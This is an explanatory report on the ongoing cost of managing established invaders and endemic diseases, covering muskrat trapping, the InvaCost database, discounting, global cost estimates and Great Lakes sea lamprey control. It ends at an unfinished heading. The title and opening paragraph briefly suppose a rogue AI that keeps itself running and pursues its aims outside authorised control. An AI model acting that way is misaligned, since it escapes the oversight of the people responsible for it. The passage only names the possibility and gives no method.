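# The recurring cost of managing established invaders, endemic diseases and, potentially, rogue AI

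## What does it mean to manage a problem indefinitely, and how is the cost counted?

Some harmful populations spread too far for anyone to remove them. Invasive animals, diseases such as malaria and networks of hijacked computers have all done so in some places. Governments, firms and households then pay every year to keep the numbers down, and they also bear any damage that continues. Rogue AI, meaning an AI system that keeps itself running and pursues its aims outside anyone's authorised control, could in principle spread this far too. Whether it makes sense to keep paying depends on what removal would cost and whether it would work.

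The muskrat, a burrowing North American rodent that Europeans imported for its fur, was eradicated in Britain but is still being managed in the Netherlands. Escaped muskrats lived wild in Britain from 1929 to 1937. Press reports claimed there were a million, but there were fewer than 4,500, and a government campaign wiped them out within five years. *The Muskrat's New Frontier* (Coates, 2020) credits an early start, small and concentrated infestations, enough money and German expertise. In the Netherlands, where muskrats tunnel into the dykes, professional trappers have worked against them since 1941. For years the Dutch water authorities aimed only to keep the catch at or below 0.15 animals per kilometre of waterway. In June 2019 they switched to complete removal, and *Number of muskrats in our region remains stable*, a notice from the water authority Noorderzijlvest, gives 2034 as the target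 date. The national catch rose from about 54,000 in 2018 to 84,438 in 2025, though this can reflect more intensive trapping as well as more animals.

### Suppression, elimination and eradication

*Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* counts a species as *established* once it has a self-sustaining population in the wild, which means it needs no further introductions. A computer program can also be called established if it keeps spreading after its author stops releasing it. The equivalent word for diseases is *endemic*, which the *Epidemiology Glossary* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines as constant presence within a geographic area or population group. Neither word indicates severity, so a disease can be endemic with a few cases a year or with millions.

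The terms for the response are less settled. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives the definitions that a workshop of specialists discussed in 1997, which classify responses by how far they reduce the disease and whether the work can ever stop.

- *Suppression*, which health agencies usually call control, brings a disease down to a locally acceptable level. The work has to continue. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
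- *Elimination* brings it to zero in a defined area. The work still has to continue, because the disease can return. Measles is an example.
- *Eradication* brings it to zero worldwide and for good, after which the work can stop. Smallpox is the example.

For a pest that is native somewhere, eradication should mean zero everywhere it could return from, not zero worldwide, since nobody wants to rid North America of muskrats. By that standard, the Dutch policy of "complete removal" is elimination, not eradication. Zappeij-Ploeger, Pot and Bos (2020), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Invasive Muskrat Control in the Netherlands*, assumed twelve years of trapping at 400,000 hours a year, then 200,000 hours a year along the borders with no end date. Unlike Britain, the Netherlands has a land border to patrol, and animals keep coming: in the northeast of the country, trappers made 80 percent of their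 2025 catch near Germany.

CDC also published a rival proposal that replaces "elimination" with "regional eradication." As a result, two governments can announce that they have eradicated the same disease and mean different things, and one of them may still be spending a large amount on it every year.

Suppression has no natural end because the population recovers when control stops, so the spending has to continue. *Evidence for the effectiveness of controlling muskrat* compared Dutch sites with different trapping histories. Muskrat numbers stayed low where trapping continued. They were high at a site that had not been trapped for more than eight years, and they rose at sites where trapping had stopped for three years.

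### What goes into a year's cost

The *recurring cost* of a suppressed population is the sum of management spending and residual damage in a typical year. *Management spending* pays for preventing, detecting, removing or containing the threat. *Residual damage* is the loss that continues despite that spending, such as eaten crops, collapsed riverbanks and working days lost to illness.

Suppose an agency spends 25 million dollars a year on a pest, and farmers and property owners still lose 75 million. Someone could report the pest's annual cost as 25 million, 75 million or 100 million dollars, depending on whether they count the spending, the remaining losses or both. People often cite the avoided cost as well. If the pest would do 375 million dollars of damage without the programme, the programme prevents 300 million of it. That 300 million does not belong in the total because nobody pays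 it.

Management spending and damage also move in opposite directions. In the Dutch comparison, keeping muskrat numbers down means a large wage bill for trappers and little damage. Without control, trapping wages would eventually fall to zero, but the water authorities would have to lay wire mesh along 17,800 kilometres of essential dykes, and unprotected banks elsewhere would need far more repair. Low management spending can therefore mean either a small problem or a neglected one, and readers can't tell which without the damage figure.

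InvaCost, a public database of the reported costs of invasive species, classifies each cost as damage or management, and as one-time or potentially ongoing. In *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2020) warn against simply adding up its costs, because the entries cover different areas and periods and some overlap.

One-off costs need converting before they can sit beside annual ones. An agency that builds a dam or barrier pays for it once and uses it for decades, so the fair annual charge spreads the price over the working life. Take an invented barrier that costs 60 million dollars and lasts 50 years. Plain division gives 1.2 million a year. That leaves out the return the same money could have earned elsewhere. The usual correction treats the barrier like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments of

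K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where K is the price, r the interest rate and n the life in years. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) sets 3.25 percent for US federal water projects in fiscal year 2026, and at that rate the barrier costs about 2.4 million a year, twice the plain figure. InvaCost uses plain division, and divides by the period that the original source covered. A barrier whose source covers only two years of construction would thus appear as two very expensive years.

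Agencies can read management spending off their own accounts. Damage falls on many people who keep no shared record of it, so analysts usually have to estimate it, often by scaling up losses from a few sites. Diagne and colleagues draw two distinctions that are easy to confuse with each other. The first is whether the cost has actually occurred ("observed") or is only expected ("potential"). The second is whether the source took the cost from field information or extrapolated it with a model.

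The choice of which costs to include can change totals greatly. *Building a synthesis of economic costs of biological invasions in New Zealand* began with 810 yearly cost entries from the InvaCost database. Of these, 453 recorded costs that had occurred, and 368 of those also passed the database's reliability check. Keeping only the 368 cut the dollar total by 87 percent. InvaCost rates an entry as highly reliable if its source is peer-reviewed or official, or documents its method, so an entry can pass the check and still be wrong. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* describes many older global totals as resting on unsupported extrapolations or undocumented sources.

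Deaths are even harder to include. An analyst can put a dollar value on a life and add it to the budget, but the total then depends mostly on the value chosen. Dowdle reports that the 1997 workshop preferred to state a disease programme's outcome in health terms, so that spending is counted in dollars and the benefit in illness or deaths prevented. InvaCost has a similar problem with harm to nature that has no market price, such as the loss of a native species. Analysts can estimate what people would pay to prevent that loss, but Diagne and colleagues advise against routinely adding such values to the other costs.

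### Turning an endless bill into one sum

To make costs from different years comparable, InvaCost adjusts for inflation by multiplying each cost by the ratio of consumer prices in 2017 to those in the year of the estimate. If the price index was 80 in that year and 100 in 2017, a cost of 8 million becomes 10 million. Costs outside the United States also require a currency conversion, and the result depends on whether the analyst uses market exchange rates or rates that allow for differences in local prices.

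The second adjustment, discounting, applies even without inflation. A dollar due in ten years is a lighter burden than a dollar due today because whoever owes it can invest a smaller sum now and let it grow. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example using a 7 percent discount rate. An ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it first applies one year after the base year, $175 million after two years and $163 million after three.

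Adding up every future year in this way gives the *present value*. For a constant annual cost C, starting a year from now and never ending, at discount rate r:

C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + C/(1 + r)³ + … = C/r

It is easiest to picture as an endowment. A fund of C/r that earns r each year yields exactly C, forever, without shrinking. If the cost instead grows at a steady rate g, each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before, and the sum becomes

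C/(r − g)

where C is the first year's payment. This holds only when g is below r. If the bill grows as fast as the discount rate or faster, the terms never shrink, the total has no limit, and no endowment is big enough.

The agency's 25 million dollars a year gives these results:

| Discount rate | Bill stays flat | Bill grows 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 833 million | 2.5 billion |
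| 7 percent | 357 million | 500 million |

The estimated cost of the same programme ranges from 357 million to 2.5 billion dollars, depending only on the assumptions used. The largest figure is the most sensitive to them. About three quarters of the 2.5 billion comes from payments more than thirty years away, and the total would double to 5 billion if costs grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 2. Including the 75 million of residual damage would multiply every entry in the table by four, provided the damage grew at the same rate as the costs.

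The two discount rates in the table come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on analysing regulations. It used 3 percent where a cost displaces consumption and 7 percent where it displaces private investment. The Biden administration replaced both with a single 2 percent rate in 2023, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the 2003 version returned in February 2025. At 2 percent, the flat bill would be worth 1.25 billion dollars. The growing bill would have no finite value, so a change in federal guidance can determine whether the formula gives an answer for a cost of this kind.

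A common mistake is to mix up the adjustments for inflation and discounting. A *nominal* discount rate includes expected inflation, while a *real* rate leaves it out. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (OMB, 2026), an annual memo from the US Office of Management and Budget, lists the two separately and assigns the nominal rates, currently 3.4 to 4.1 percent depending on the term, to nominal payments. With a real rate of 3 percent and inflation of 2 percent, the nominal rate is about 5.06 percent. Someone who states the 25 million in constant prices but discounts at 5.06 percent in effect removes inflation twice, and gets 494 million instead of 833 million. The memo's rates are not meant for regulatory analysis or for benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

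Dowdle doubted that these techniques suit eradication, because it was unclear to the workshop how, or even whether, to discount effects that never end. Many analysts avoid the problem by counting only over a fixed period. Zappeij-Ploeger and colleagues, for instance, use thirty years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the constant annual cost of 25 million dollars has a present value of 490 million dollars over thirty years, a little under three fifths of its value in perpetuity.

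### Four questions to ask of any figure

1. Who pays? An agency's budget leaves out what farmers, patients or householders lose, and the people who bear the damage are often not the people who decide how much to spend on preventing it.
2. For what? The figure may cover management spending, residual damage or both. It may come from accounts or from a model, and it may include a price for lives or for nature.
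3. Over which years? A total for a decade looks ten times worse than an annual average of the same costs. The year whose prices the author used matters too, and for a present value so do the discount rate and the cut-off date.
4. Compared with what alternative? Set against no control, the agency's 25 million looks like a bargain, because it prevents 300 million dollars of damage a year. Set against a one-time eradication campaign that would cost 400 million and was sure to work, it is a bargain at 7 percent and a poor deal at 3, even before anyone counts the 75 million that the pest still destroys each year.

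## How much do biological invasions cost the world each year?

Published estimates of the global cost of invasive species range from about 12 billion to 423 billion dollars a year, and one alternative calculation gives 5.4 trillion for 2017. Most of these estimates draw on the InvaCost database. They differ mainly because researchers select different entries, spread the costs over different numbers of years, or add estimates for countries that have no entries. Amounts from InvaCost are in 2017 US dollars.

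### How InvaCost turns papers into yearly costs

The compilers, Diagne and colleagues, started in December 2017 by searching Web of Science, an index of academic journals, for papers that combined a word like "invasive" or "exotic" with a word like "cost" or "dollar". They excluded medical terms because "invasive" also describes surgery. The search produced 16,875 records, of which 1,333 looked relevant after screening. They found about 430 more documents through Google Scholar and the websites of governments, universities and non-profit organisations. They also ran a separate search for disease-carrying mosquitoes and asked specialists for material on Russia and China, where they had found little. Two people checked each document, and a third helped when they disagreed. The compilers left out figures that combined native and invasive pests.

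The first version held 2,419 cost estimates from 849 sources, covering 343 species and 90 countries. Each estimate has its own entry, which lists the source, the species, the place, the years, the economic sector affected and the original amount and currency. Labels show whether the cost is for damage or management, whether it is observed or potential, and whether the estimate's reliability is high or low. Where a source gave several figures for the same case, such as the cost of different control plans for one population, the compilers entered the median.

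They then converted each amount to US dollars at the exchange rate for the year of the estimate and adjusted it to 2017 using US inflation. Multi-year costs are divided evenly among their years, so one entry can become many. In *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022) started from 13,123 entries, which became more than 31,000 yearly ones after this division. Studies often quote the larger count, which can make the evidence look more extensive than it is.

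Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021), in *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, found that more than half of the entries they examined lacked a clear start or end year. They filled the gaps from context or from the publication date. If a cost seemed to recur but the source gave no duration, they counted it for one year only. As a check, they also assumed that every such cost continued until 2017, which raised the estimate for that year to 5.405 trillion dollars, 33 times the highest figure in their main results. Surely many control programmes lasted longer than a year and some ended before 2017, but the database does not contain the information needed to choose an estimate between these extremes.

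For its main results, the 2021 team started with 2,419 costs. It removed 539 that were potential rather than actual, then 531 that failed the reliability check, then a few with no known start year, which left 1,319.

InvaCost has since grown to 13,553 entries on 954 species in 175 countries. Much of this growth comes from wider searches, which now include sources in more than 22 languages, so the number of entries is a poor measure of whether invasions are getting more expensive. Cuthbert and colleagues report that adding non-English sources raised the minimum global total from 1.3 trillion to 1.5 trillion dollars.

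### Why 26.8 billion and 162.7 billion can both be right

The 1,319 entries add up to 1.288 trillion dollars for 1970 to 2017. Divided by 48 years, that is 26.8 billion a year. Diagne and colleagues describe the total as a minimum. The yearly averages for each period are very uneven:

| Period | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 0.7 billion |
| 1980s | 1.2 billion |
| 1990s | 20.3 billion |
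| 2000s | 83.3 billion |
| 2010–2017 | 29.2 billion |

Nearly two thirds of the total cost falls in the 2000s. The drop after 2009 is probably not real, because costs often take several years to be published.

To correct for this delay, the team fitted trend lines to the yearly costs, leaving out the latest years, for which they expected less than a quarter of the costs to have been published. Their estimates for 2017 ranged from 46.8 billion to 162.7 billion dollars, depending on the statistical method. The paper's summary gives only the highest estimate. The team also assumed that the true trend could rise or level off but not fall, because the number of invasive species keeps growing. The assumption about species is reasonable, but ruling out a fall in costs meant that the model could not have provided strong evidence against rising costs.

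The average is lower than the modelled figure because it includes the 1970s and 1980s, when recorded costs were tiny, while the modelled figure describes the last year of a rising trend. The team found that costs roughly tripled every decade. At that rate, the cost in the last year of a 48-year period is about five times the period's average. Five times 26.8 billion is 134 billion, which lies inside the modelled range.

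Costs that triple every decade grow by 11.6 percent a year and double about every six years. This rate can't be used to value a cost that never ends, because it is well above discount rates of 3 or 7 percent and the present value would be infinite. It also couldn't last a century, because invaders would run out of things to damage long before then. From 46.8 billion dollars, the bottom of the modelled range, a century of such growth would bring the yearly cost to about 2,800 trillion dollars, many times what the world economy produces today.

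Diagne and colleagues say that a similar trend would bring costs to trillions of dollars a year over the coming decade, though they also say their method was not designed for extrapolation. At their own rate, $162.7 billion would triple to $488 billion by 2027, well short of trillions. An estimate of a perpetual cost is much easier to defend if it stays flat or grows no faster than the economy.

### Estimating the countries with no data

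About 79 percent of the data behind the 2021 totals came from North America, Oceania and Europe. Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs*, tried to estimate some of the missing costs. They took 162 species with reliable national cost figures and looked for other countries where those species live but nobody has reported a cost.

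They first estimated how much of each country would suit each species. A species distribution model does this by comparing the places where people have recorded the species with climate, terrain and road density. The researchers then scaled the known costs to the countries without any. If country A has reported a cost and country B has not, the estimate for B is

cost in A × (GDP of B ÷ GDP of A)^a × (population of B ÷ population of A)^b × (farmland of B ÷ farmland of A)^c × (suitable area of B ÷ suitable area of A)^d

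They chose the exponents a to d that best fitted the countries with data. An exponent of 0 means the factor makes no difference, and an exponent of 1 means costs rise in proportion to it. When several countries had reported costs for a species, they averaged the results. They also adjusted the suitable area for the time since the species arrived, and combined this method with a second statistical model.

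For the 162 species, the total cost for 1960 to 2022 rose from a recorded 126.81 billion dollars to an estimated 784.24 billion, or 12.45 billion a year. The uncertainty range for the total is 228 billion to 5,025 billion. The annual estimate is lower than the earlier figure of 26.8 billion, even though it fills gaps in the records. It covers only 17 percent of the species in the database, and the team left out six exceptionally large costs before fitting the model. The 1.288 trillion total should not be multiplied by six, because the sixfold increase applies only to these 162 species, whose recorded costs are about a tenth of that total.

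Larger figures in the news probably come from the original version of the paper. AFP's *Invasive species cost trillions in damages* (2025) reported more than 2.2 trillion dollars since 1960, or about 35 billion a year, and said this was 17 times higher than previous estimates. The journal issued an *Author Correction* (2025) that October, which reduced the total to 784 billion dollars. An earlier draft, described in the journal's *Peer Review File*, had a total of 529 billion. All three totals are for 162 species.

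One reviewer of that draft objected that reporting costs to two decimal places implied false precision, and wondered how many of the estimates had ranges that would include zero. The same reviewer calculated that doubling a country's suitable area raised its estimated cost by only about 10 percent, so the new maps affected the estimates much less than GDP and the time since the species arrived. Reviewers also pointed out that most of the cost data came from rich countries, where labour is expensive and farms work differently, and that a species does not occupy every place that would suit it.

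The published paper addresses some of this. Soto and colleagues added the uncertainty range and tested the model by leaving out one data point at a time. They argue that their scaling method doesn't treat all suitable land as damaged, because the exponent on area can shrink towards zero if area doesn't predict cost. They concede that costs in developed countries may not fully carry over to poorer ones. The uncertainty is still large. Their better model of damage explains about half of the variation in the costs it was fitted to, and their better model of management spending explains about a quarter. For some small countries the estimated cost exceeds GDP, which they attribute to the size of those economies and ordinary model error.

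### The IPBES figure and older totals

The most widely endorsed global estimate is probably the 423 billion dollars a year published in 2023 by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a body through which governments commission scientific assessments. Bradshaw, Hulme and colleagues (2024) cite it as the global cost in *Damage costs from invasive species exceed management expenditure*. The IPBES estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study. If that study's highest modelled figure for 2017 kept tripling every decade, it would not reach 423 billion until about 2026, three years after IPBES published its estimate. The IPBES estimate therefore implies either a higher starting point or a steeper trend.

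Older estimates were often higher too. A well-known global estimate that David Pimentel and colleagues published in 2001 is above the range Diagne and colleagues gave in 2021 for the year 2000, which was 5.6 to 32.6 billion dollars. Diagne and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their stricter choice of data, preference for reported costs over hypothetical calculations, and assumptions about how costs change over time. A synthesis more recent than Pimentel's, which Diagne and colleagues cited when they introduced their database, put the cost of invasive insects alone at 76 billion dollars a year or more, almost three times the average they later calculated for all invasive species together.

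| Estimate | Cost per year | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues, corrected | 12.45 billion | Average for 1960–2022, 162 species, with estimates for missing countries |
| Diagne and colleagues, recorded costs | 26.8 billion | Average for 1970–2017, strictest entries |
| Diagne and colleagues, modelled | 46.8 to 162.7 billion | The year 2017 |
| IPBES | 423 billion | Global annual cost, published in 2023 |
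| Diagne and colleagues, undated costs assumed to continue | 5,405 billion | The year 2017 |

### How much could the totals be wrong?

Adding or removing one report can change which species look most expensive, and sometimes the total. In the data that Cuthbert and colleagues used, damage from 1960 to 2020 came to 1,130.6 billion dollars, including 216.6 billion in 2004 alone. The ten costliest groups of species in the 2021 study include the Formosan termite, based on nine estimates, and a honeybee subspecies, based on three. Vertebrates appear to receive the most spending on prevention because of a single Mexican programme to watch for invasive fish.

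A large entry can also be wrong. A paper published in May 2021 estimated that invasive species cost African agriculture 3.66 trillion dollars a year, more than the continent's entire GDP of about 2.6 trillion. The researchers had applied the cost of weeding a square kilometre to each hectare, which is a hundredth of that area. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors crop estimate that was off by a factor of 60* (2021), two co-authors had checked all the calculations before submission, and the reviewers did not question the total. Readers noticed the problem, and the corrected figure was 65.58 billion. Such an error would pass InvaCost's reliability check because the paper was peer-reviewed. The original figure for one year was nearly three times the 1.288 trillion that the 2021 global study found for the whole world over 48 years.

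Smaller distortions are also common. The first digits of the costs in InvaCost depart considerably from Benford's law, the pattern in which many kinds of financial data start with lower digits more often than higher ones. This suggests that people often round costs upwards. Global macroeconomic data depart from the law by about as much, so InvaCost is not unusually bad in this respect.

It is also unclear how much of the upward trend is real. More researchers now study invasion costs, and their reports raise the recorded total even if the damage stays the same. Diagne and colleagues accept that they cannot separate rising costs from rising reporting. Cuthbert and colleagues reply that recorded costs have grown faster than the number of publications reporting them, so reporting cannot be the only cause. This is a fair answer to the simplest version of the objection, but if newer studies cover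 whole countries where older ones covered single sites, the cost per publication will rise without any change in the damage. The tripling rate is better read as the growth of recorded costs.

Many countries and most invasive species are still missing from the data. Only about 3 percent of invasive species have any cost data, Bradshaw and colleagues note. In the 2021 study, plants account for just 8.9 billion of the 1.288 trillion dollars, although they are a major group of invaders. When Soto and colleagues filled gaps in the data, plants became the second most expensive group. Diagne and colleagues conclude that the true global cost is much higher than the recorded one, and they are very likely right. But researchers tend to study the worst invaders first, so the missing species may cost less on average, and extrapolating from the 3 percent with data could overstate the total.

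Some costs rarely reach InvaCost. Budgets often leave out the salaries of permanent staff, and farmers don't bill anyone for their own weeding. The African study shows how much such omissions can matter. Even after correction, it puts the cost to agriculture, including weeding, at 65.58 billion dollars a year. Soto and colleagues' estimate for all of Africa, after filling in the missing countries, is 116.92 billion for 63 years, or less than 2 billion a year. The annual figures differ 35-fold, though the two studies also cover different species and use different methods. InvaCost also underrepresents diseases that spread to new regions and harms without a market price.

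Diagne and colleagues advise treating their results as orders of magnitude, so the recorded and modelled figures support only a broad range for the global cost, from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Management spending and damage

For 1960 to 2020, Cuthbert and colleagues found 95.3 billion dollars of management spending and the 1,130.6 billion of damage mentioned above, a ratio of about 1 to 12. The management spending breaks down as follows:

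| Purpose | Total for 1960–2020 |
|---|---|
| Keeping species out, before invasion | 2.8 billion |
| Eradicating, containing or controlling them, after invasion | 72.7 billion |
| Research, education and administration | 15.6 billion |
| More than one of these | 4.2 billion |

Including low-reliability and potential costs raises the totals to 307.9 billion for management and 5,118.6 billion for damage, but the general pattern stays the same. The exact sums are less stable. Bradshaw and colleagues, who also kept only reliable, observed costs, started from 147.5 billion of management spending and 1,578 billion of damage.

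The figure for prevention is particularly doubtful because it works out at 46.6 million dollars a year for the entire world, which is implausibly little for all quarantine and border inspection. The database has management spending for 83 of its 204 countries and prevention spending for only 24. Border agencies also inspect for many threats at once, so it is difficult to say how much of their budget is for invasive species.

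The line between prevention and control is also blurry. Cuthbert and colleagues praise New Zealand for removing a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport for about 1.4 million New Zealand dollars. An established population would have caused at least 318 million a year in damage. They present this as a success for spending before invasion, but the database counts removing a population that has already arrived as spending after invasion. The example is good evidence for acting early, but including it would make the prevention total smaller relative to the control total.

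Bradshaw and colleagues compared 56 countries over 2000 to 2020. They divided the years into three-year periods and resampled each country's records so that they could compare countries with many reports to those with few. For each country they calculated the ratio of damage to management spending. Countries that import more goods and services per person tended to have lower ratios, and imports alone explained about 22 percent of the variation. The researchers conclude that countries with more trade face more invasions but are better able to limit the damage. They removed GDP per person from the analysis because it was so closely correlated with imports, so the result may reflect wealth as much as trade. A study covered by KNKX (2026) also found that invasive species did more harm where governments had less capacity to respond.

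Poor record-keeping could produce some of this pattern. Management spending often appears only in obscure government reports, while damage is more likely to appear in academic articles. If a poor country's spending goes unrecorded, its ratio looks worse than it is. Unrecorded damage makes the ratio look better. In Cuthbert and colleagues' data, damage is 77 times management spending in Asia but only 3 times in Africa. It is more likely that much of Africa's damage has never been measured than that African governments spend far more generously on invasions than Asian ones.

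### Does the gap prove that countries spend too little?

Even with perfect data, a ratio of 1 to 12 would not show that management is underfunded, because that depends on how much damage the next dollar would prevent. Suppose a pest does 120 million dollars of damage a year and the government spends 10 million on controlling it, which gives that ratio. The government should spend another million if doing so would prevent 5 million of damage, but not if it would prevent only 400,000.

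Low spending can also be a sign of success, because cheap and effective prevention would leave a small bill and no damage to record. Cuthbert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it is the whole explanation. Damage has grown faster than management spending, and on average a species' first recorded management cost in a country comes almost 11 years after its first recorded damage. The delay is better evidence of underspending than the ratio, because it suggests that governments often wait until the harm is obvious, though it still depends on when each cost was published. The team also estimates that each dollar of management has prevented $53.50 of damage. That is an average from a model, and its high value comes from early spending, which may no longer be possible once a species is widespread.

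High damage may instead reflect a deliberate choice or a conflict of interest. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that some countries accept the damage because control would cost more than it saved. In other cases, the people who would pay for control do not bear the loss. If an invasive insect reduces a harvest and growers pass the cost on to shoppers, the growers have little reason to pay for control, even when it would be worthwhile for society.

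InvaCost does not record whether management worked, so researchers cannot use it to tell these cases apart. Cuthbert and colleagues say this makes it currently impossible to determine how efficient management is for any species. Doing so requires following one species in one place for many years and recording both the spending and the results.

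## What does it cost to hold down sea lampreys and to live with invasive mussels?

The sea lamprey of the Great Lakes is one of the few invaders with a long public record of both spending and results. One commission plans the control work, and the governments of Canada and the United States pay for it. The zebra and quagga mussels in the same lakes have no such arrangement. Water companies, power stations, boat owners and state agencies each pay for their own pipes, repairs and inspections. Lamprey control costs at least 29 million US dollars a year. Two well-known estimates of what the mussels cost differ by a factor of about 60.

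The sea lamprey is an eel-shaped fish that clamps its sucker mouth onto larger fish and feeds on their blood. It spread through the Great Lakes about a century ago via the Welland Canal, which bypasses Niagara Falls. Lake trout catches fell by 98 percent, according to *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback* (Caroffino and Siefkes, 2026). The United States and Canada set up the Great Lakes Fishery Commission in 1955, and chemical control began a few years later.

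Control is affordable because lampreys spend their first three to six years as larvae buried in stream beds. They then swim down to the lakes, feed on fish for 12 to 18 months, return to a stream to spawn, and die. A crew can kill several years' worth of larvae at once by dosing a stream with lampricide, a poison far more toxic to lampreys than to most other animals. Some larvae always survive, so crews have to repeat the treatment.

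### The lamprey budget

The Commission also pays for fish research, coordinates fisheries agencies and does some work outside the Great Lakes, so its total budget overstates the cost of lamprey control. The cost-sharing rule helps to separate them. According to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Budget*, the United States pays 69 percent of lamprey control and Canada 31 percent, while the two countries split research and administration equally. For 2024/25 the Great Lakes Fishery Commission asked Canada for 19.6 million Canadian dollars, of which 13.15 million was for lampreys. Scaling up Canada's part gives the total for both countries:

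| Lamprey work | Canada's part (C$) | Canada's share | Implied total (C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.07 million | 31 percent | 35.7 million |
| Research | 2.07 million | 50 percent | 4.1 million |
| Both | 13.15 million | | 39.9 million |

At about 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the total is 29 million US dollars a year, including 26 million for control alone.

American spending suggests the true figure could be higher. Congress gave the Commission 52.4 million dollars for fiscal year 2026, according to *Great Lakes Provisions in the FY 2027 House Appropriations Bills* (Eastman, 2026). Subtracting 11.5 million for Lake Champlain, Lake Memphremagog and grass carp leaves 40.9 million. Under the cost-sharing rule, the Canadian request implies an American payment of only about 24 million. The other 17 million may pay for barriers, laboratories and extra research. If all 17 million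 went on lampreys, the total would be about 46 million dollars a year, so 29 to 46 million is a reasonable range.

The Commission's US tax filing for the year to September 2023, republished in Impala's *Great Lakes Fishery Commission*, splits the money differently. It lists $20 million for research, $11.1 million for lamprey management, including lampricide purchases, and $7.4 million for infrastructure such as barriers. The $11.1 million can't be taken as the whole cost of control, because Canada's fisheries department holds that country's lamprey control money and employs the Canadian crews, so that spending may never pass through the Commission's American accounts.

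Budget headlines can mislead in a similar way. The Northeast-Midwest Institute's *FY27 President’s Budget Report* describes a proposal to cut the Commission's American funding by 25 percent, to 39 million dollars. Most of the cut would come from programmes outside the Great Lakes and from grass carp work. Excluding those, funding would fall from 40.9 million to 39 million, or about 5 percent. The House bill would instead raise the total to 58 million, including 43.5 million for the Commission's core work.

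### What a year of control buys

The US Fish and Wildlife Service and Fisheries and Oceans Canada do the fieldwork under contract to the Commission. Barber and Van Kempen, in *Sea Lamprey Control in the Great Lakes 2025*, list what their crews did that year:

| Work in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Streams treated with lampricide | 93, over 2,550 km |
| Areas of still water treated | 17 |
| TFM, the main lampricide | 65.3 tonnes |
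| Bayluscide, a second lampricide | 1.6 tonnes |
| Barriers in operation | 73 |
| Streams surveyed for larvae | 468 |
| Streams with traps for counting adults | 29 |

The crews surveyed five streams for each one they treated. Surveying saves money because most streams never need poison. Lake Superior has 1,566 tributaries, but only 175 have any record of lamprey larvae, and the crews treat 62 of those every three to five years. A normal stream treatment kills about 93 percent of the larvae. In still water, crews use granules that sink to the bottom, which kill 75 percent on average.

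The 2024/25 budget request was based on treating about 110 tributaries a year. Dividing the cost of control by 110 gives roughly 325,000 Canadian dollars per tributary, but that figure also covers surveys, traps and barriers, and a large river costs far more to treat than a creek.

A barrier is a low dam or similar structure that keeps adult lampreys from reaching their spawning grounds, so nobody has to poison the water upstream. Of the 73 in use, 48 were built for the purpose and 25 were adapted from other structures. The Commission estimates that ten barriers save 8.8 million Canadian dollars a year in lampricide treatment, or 880,000 each. If a barrier lasts 50 years, the lifespan used in the tax filing, and the discount rate is 3.25 percent, those savings would justify spending up to 21.6 million Canadian dollars on it.

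That estimate can't apply to every barrier, though. The Commission also says that every ten barriers save 7.2 million kilograms of fish a year. At that rate, the existing 73 would save 53 million kilograms. But the same document says that lampreys would kill more than 100 million pounds of fish, or about 45 million kilograms, without any control. The estimate was probably based on barriers across unusually productive rivers. Even at a quarter of the claimed savings, a barrier would be worth 5.4 million Canadian dollars in saved lampricide alone.

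Lamprey control also burdens people and wildlife in ways that don't appear in its budget. Before a treatment in Michigan, Chocolay Township (2026) told farmers to stop irrigating from the stream for 24 hours and warned people who keep bait fish in stream water to use another supply. Barriers built to stop lampreys can also block migrating native fish, so lamprey control conflicts with efforts to reopen rivers.

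The Commission reports that lamprey populations in most areas of the lakes are 90 percent smaller than before control. To produce an index for each lake, crews trap and mark adults in selected streams, then estimate the number of spawners from how many marked ones they recapture. Sarnia News Today's *Sea Lamprey population down in Great Lakes except Lake Erie* (2026) gives the latest results. The last column below multiplies each 2026 index by Barber and Van Kempen's factor for converting it to a whole-lake population.

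| Lake | Target index | 2025 | 2026 | Estimated adults in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 10,421 | 40,610 | 29,767 | 138,000 |
| Michigan | 20,526 | 21,273 | 20,211 | 38,000 |
| Huron | 31,274 | 44,591 | 29,602 | 85,000 |
| Erie | 3,263 | 803 | 923 | 1,100 |
| Ontario | 14,065 | 11,584 | 7,281 | 16,000 |

Four of the lakes are now below their targets, two of them narrowly. Lake Superior is still at nearly three times its target.

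Managers try to reduce sea lampreys to a target number in each lake. For most of the lakes, the target is the average number of lampreys over a five-year period when surveys found about five recent lamprey wounds per 100 large lake trout, a rate managers considered tolerable. Lake Ontario's target is based on two fresh wounds per 100 trout, and Lake Huron's is a quarter of the average number of lampreys from 1989 to 1993. If every lake were exactly on target, about 212,000 adult lampreys would still spawn each year.

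Wounds and lamprey counts don't always match. In autumn 2024, surveys in Lake Erie found 15.8 wounds per 100 lake trout, three times the tolerable rate. When that generation of lampreys came to spawn in 2025, the index was only a quarter of its target. Lampreys may be spawning in places the traps don't represent well. In Lake Superior, managers declared lake trout fully restored in 2024 although lampreys were far above target, so either that target is stricter than the trout need or the recovery is less secure than it looks.

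### What the fish are worth

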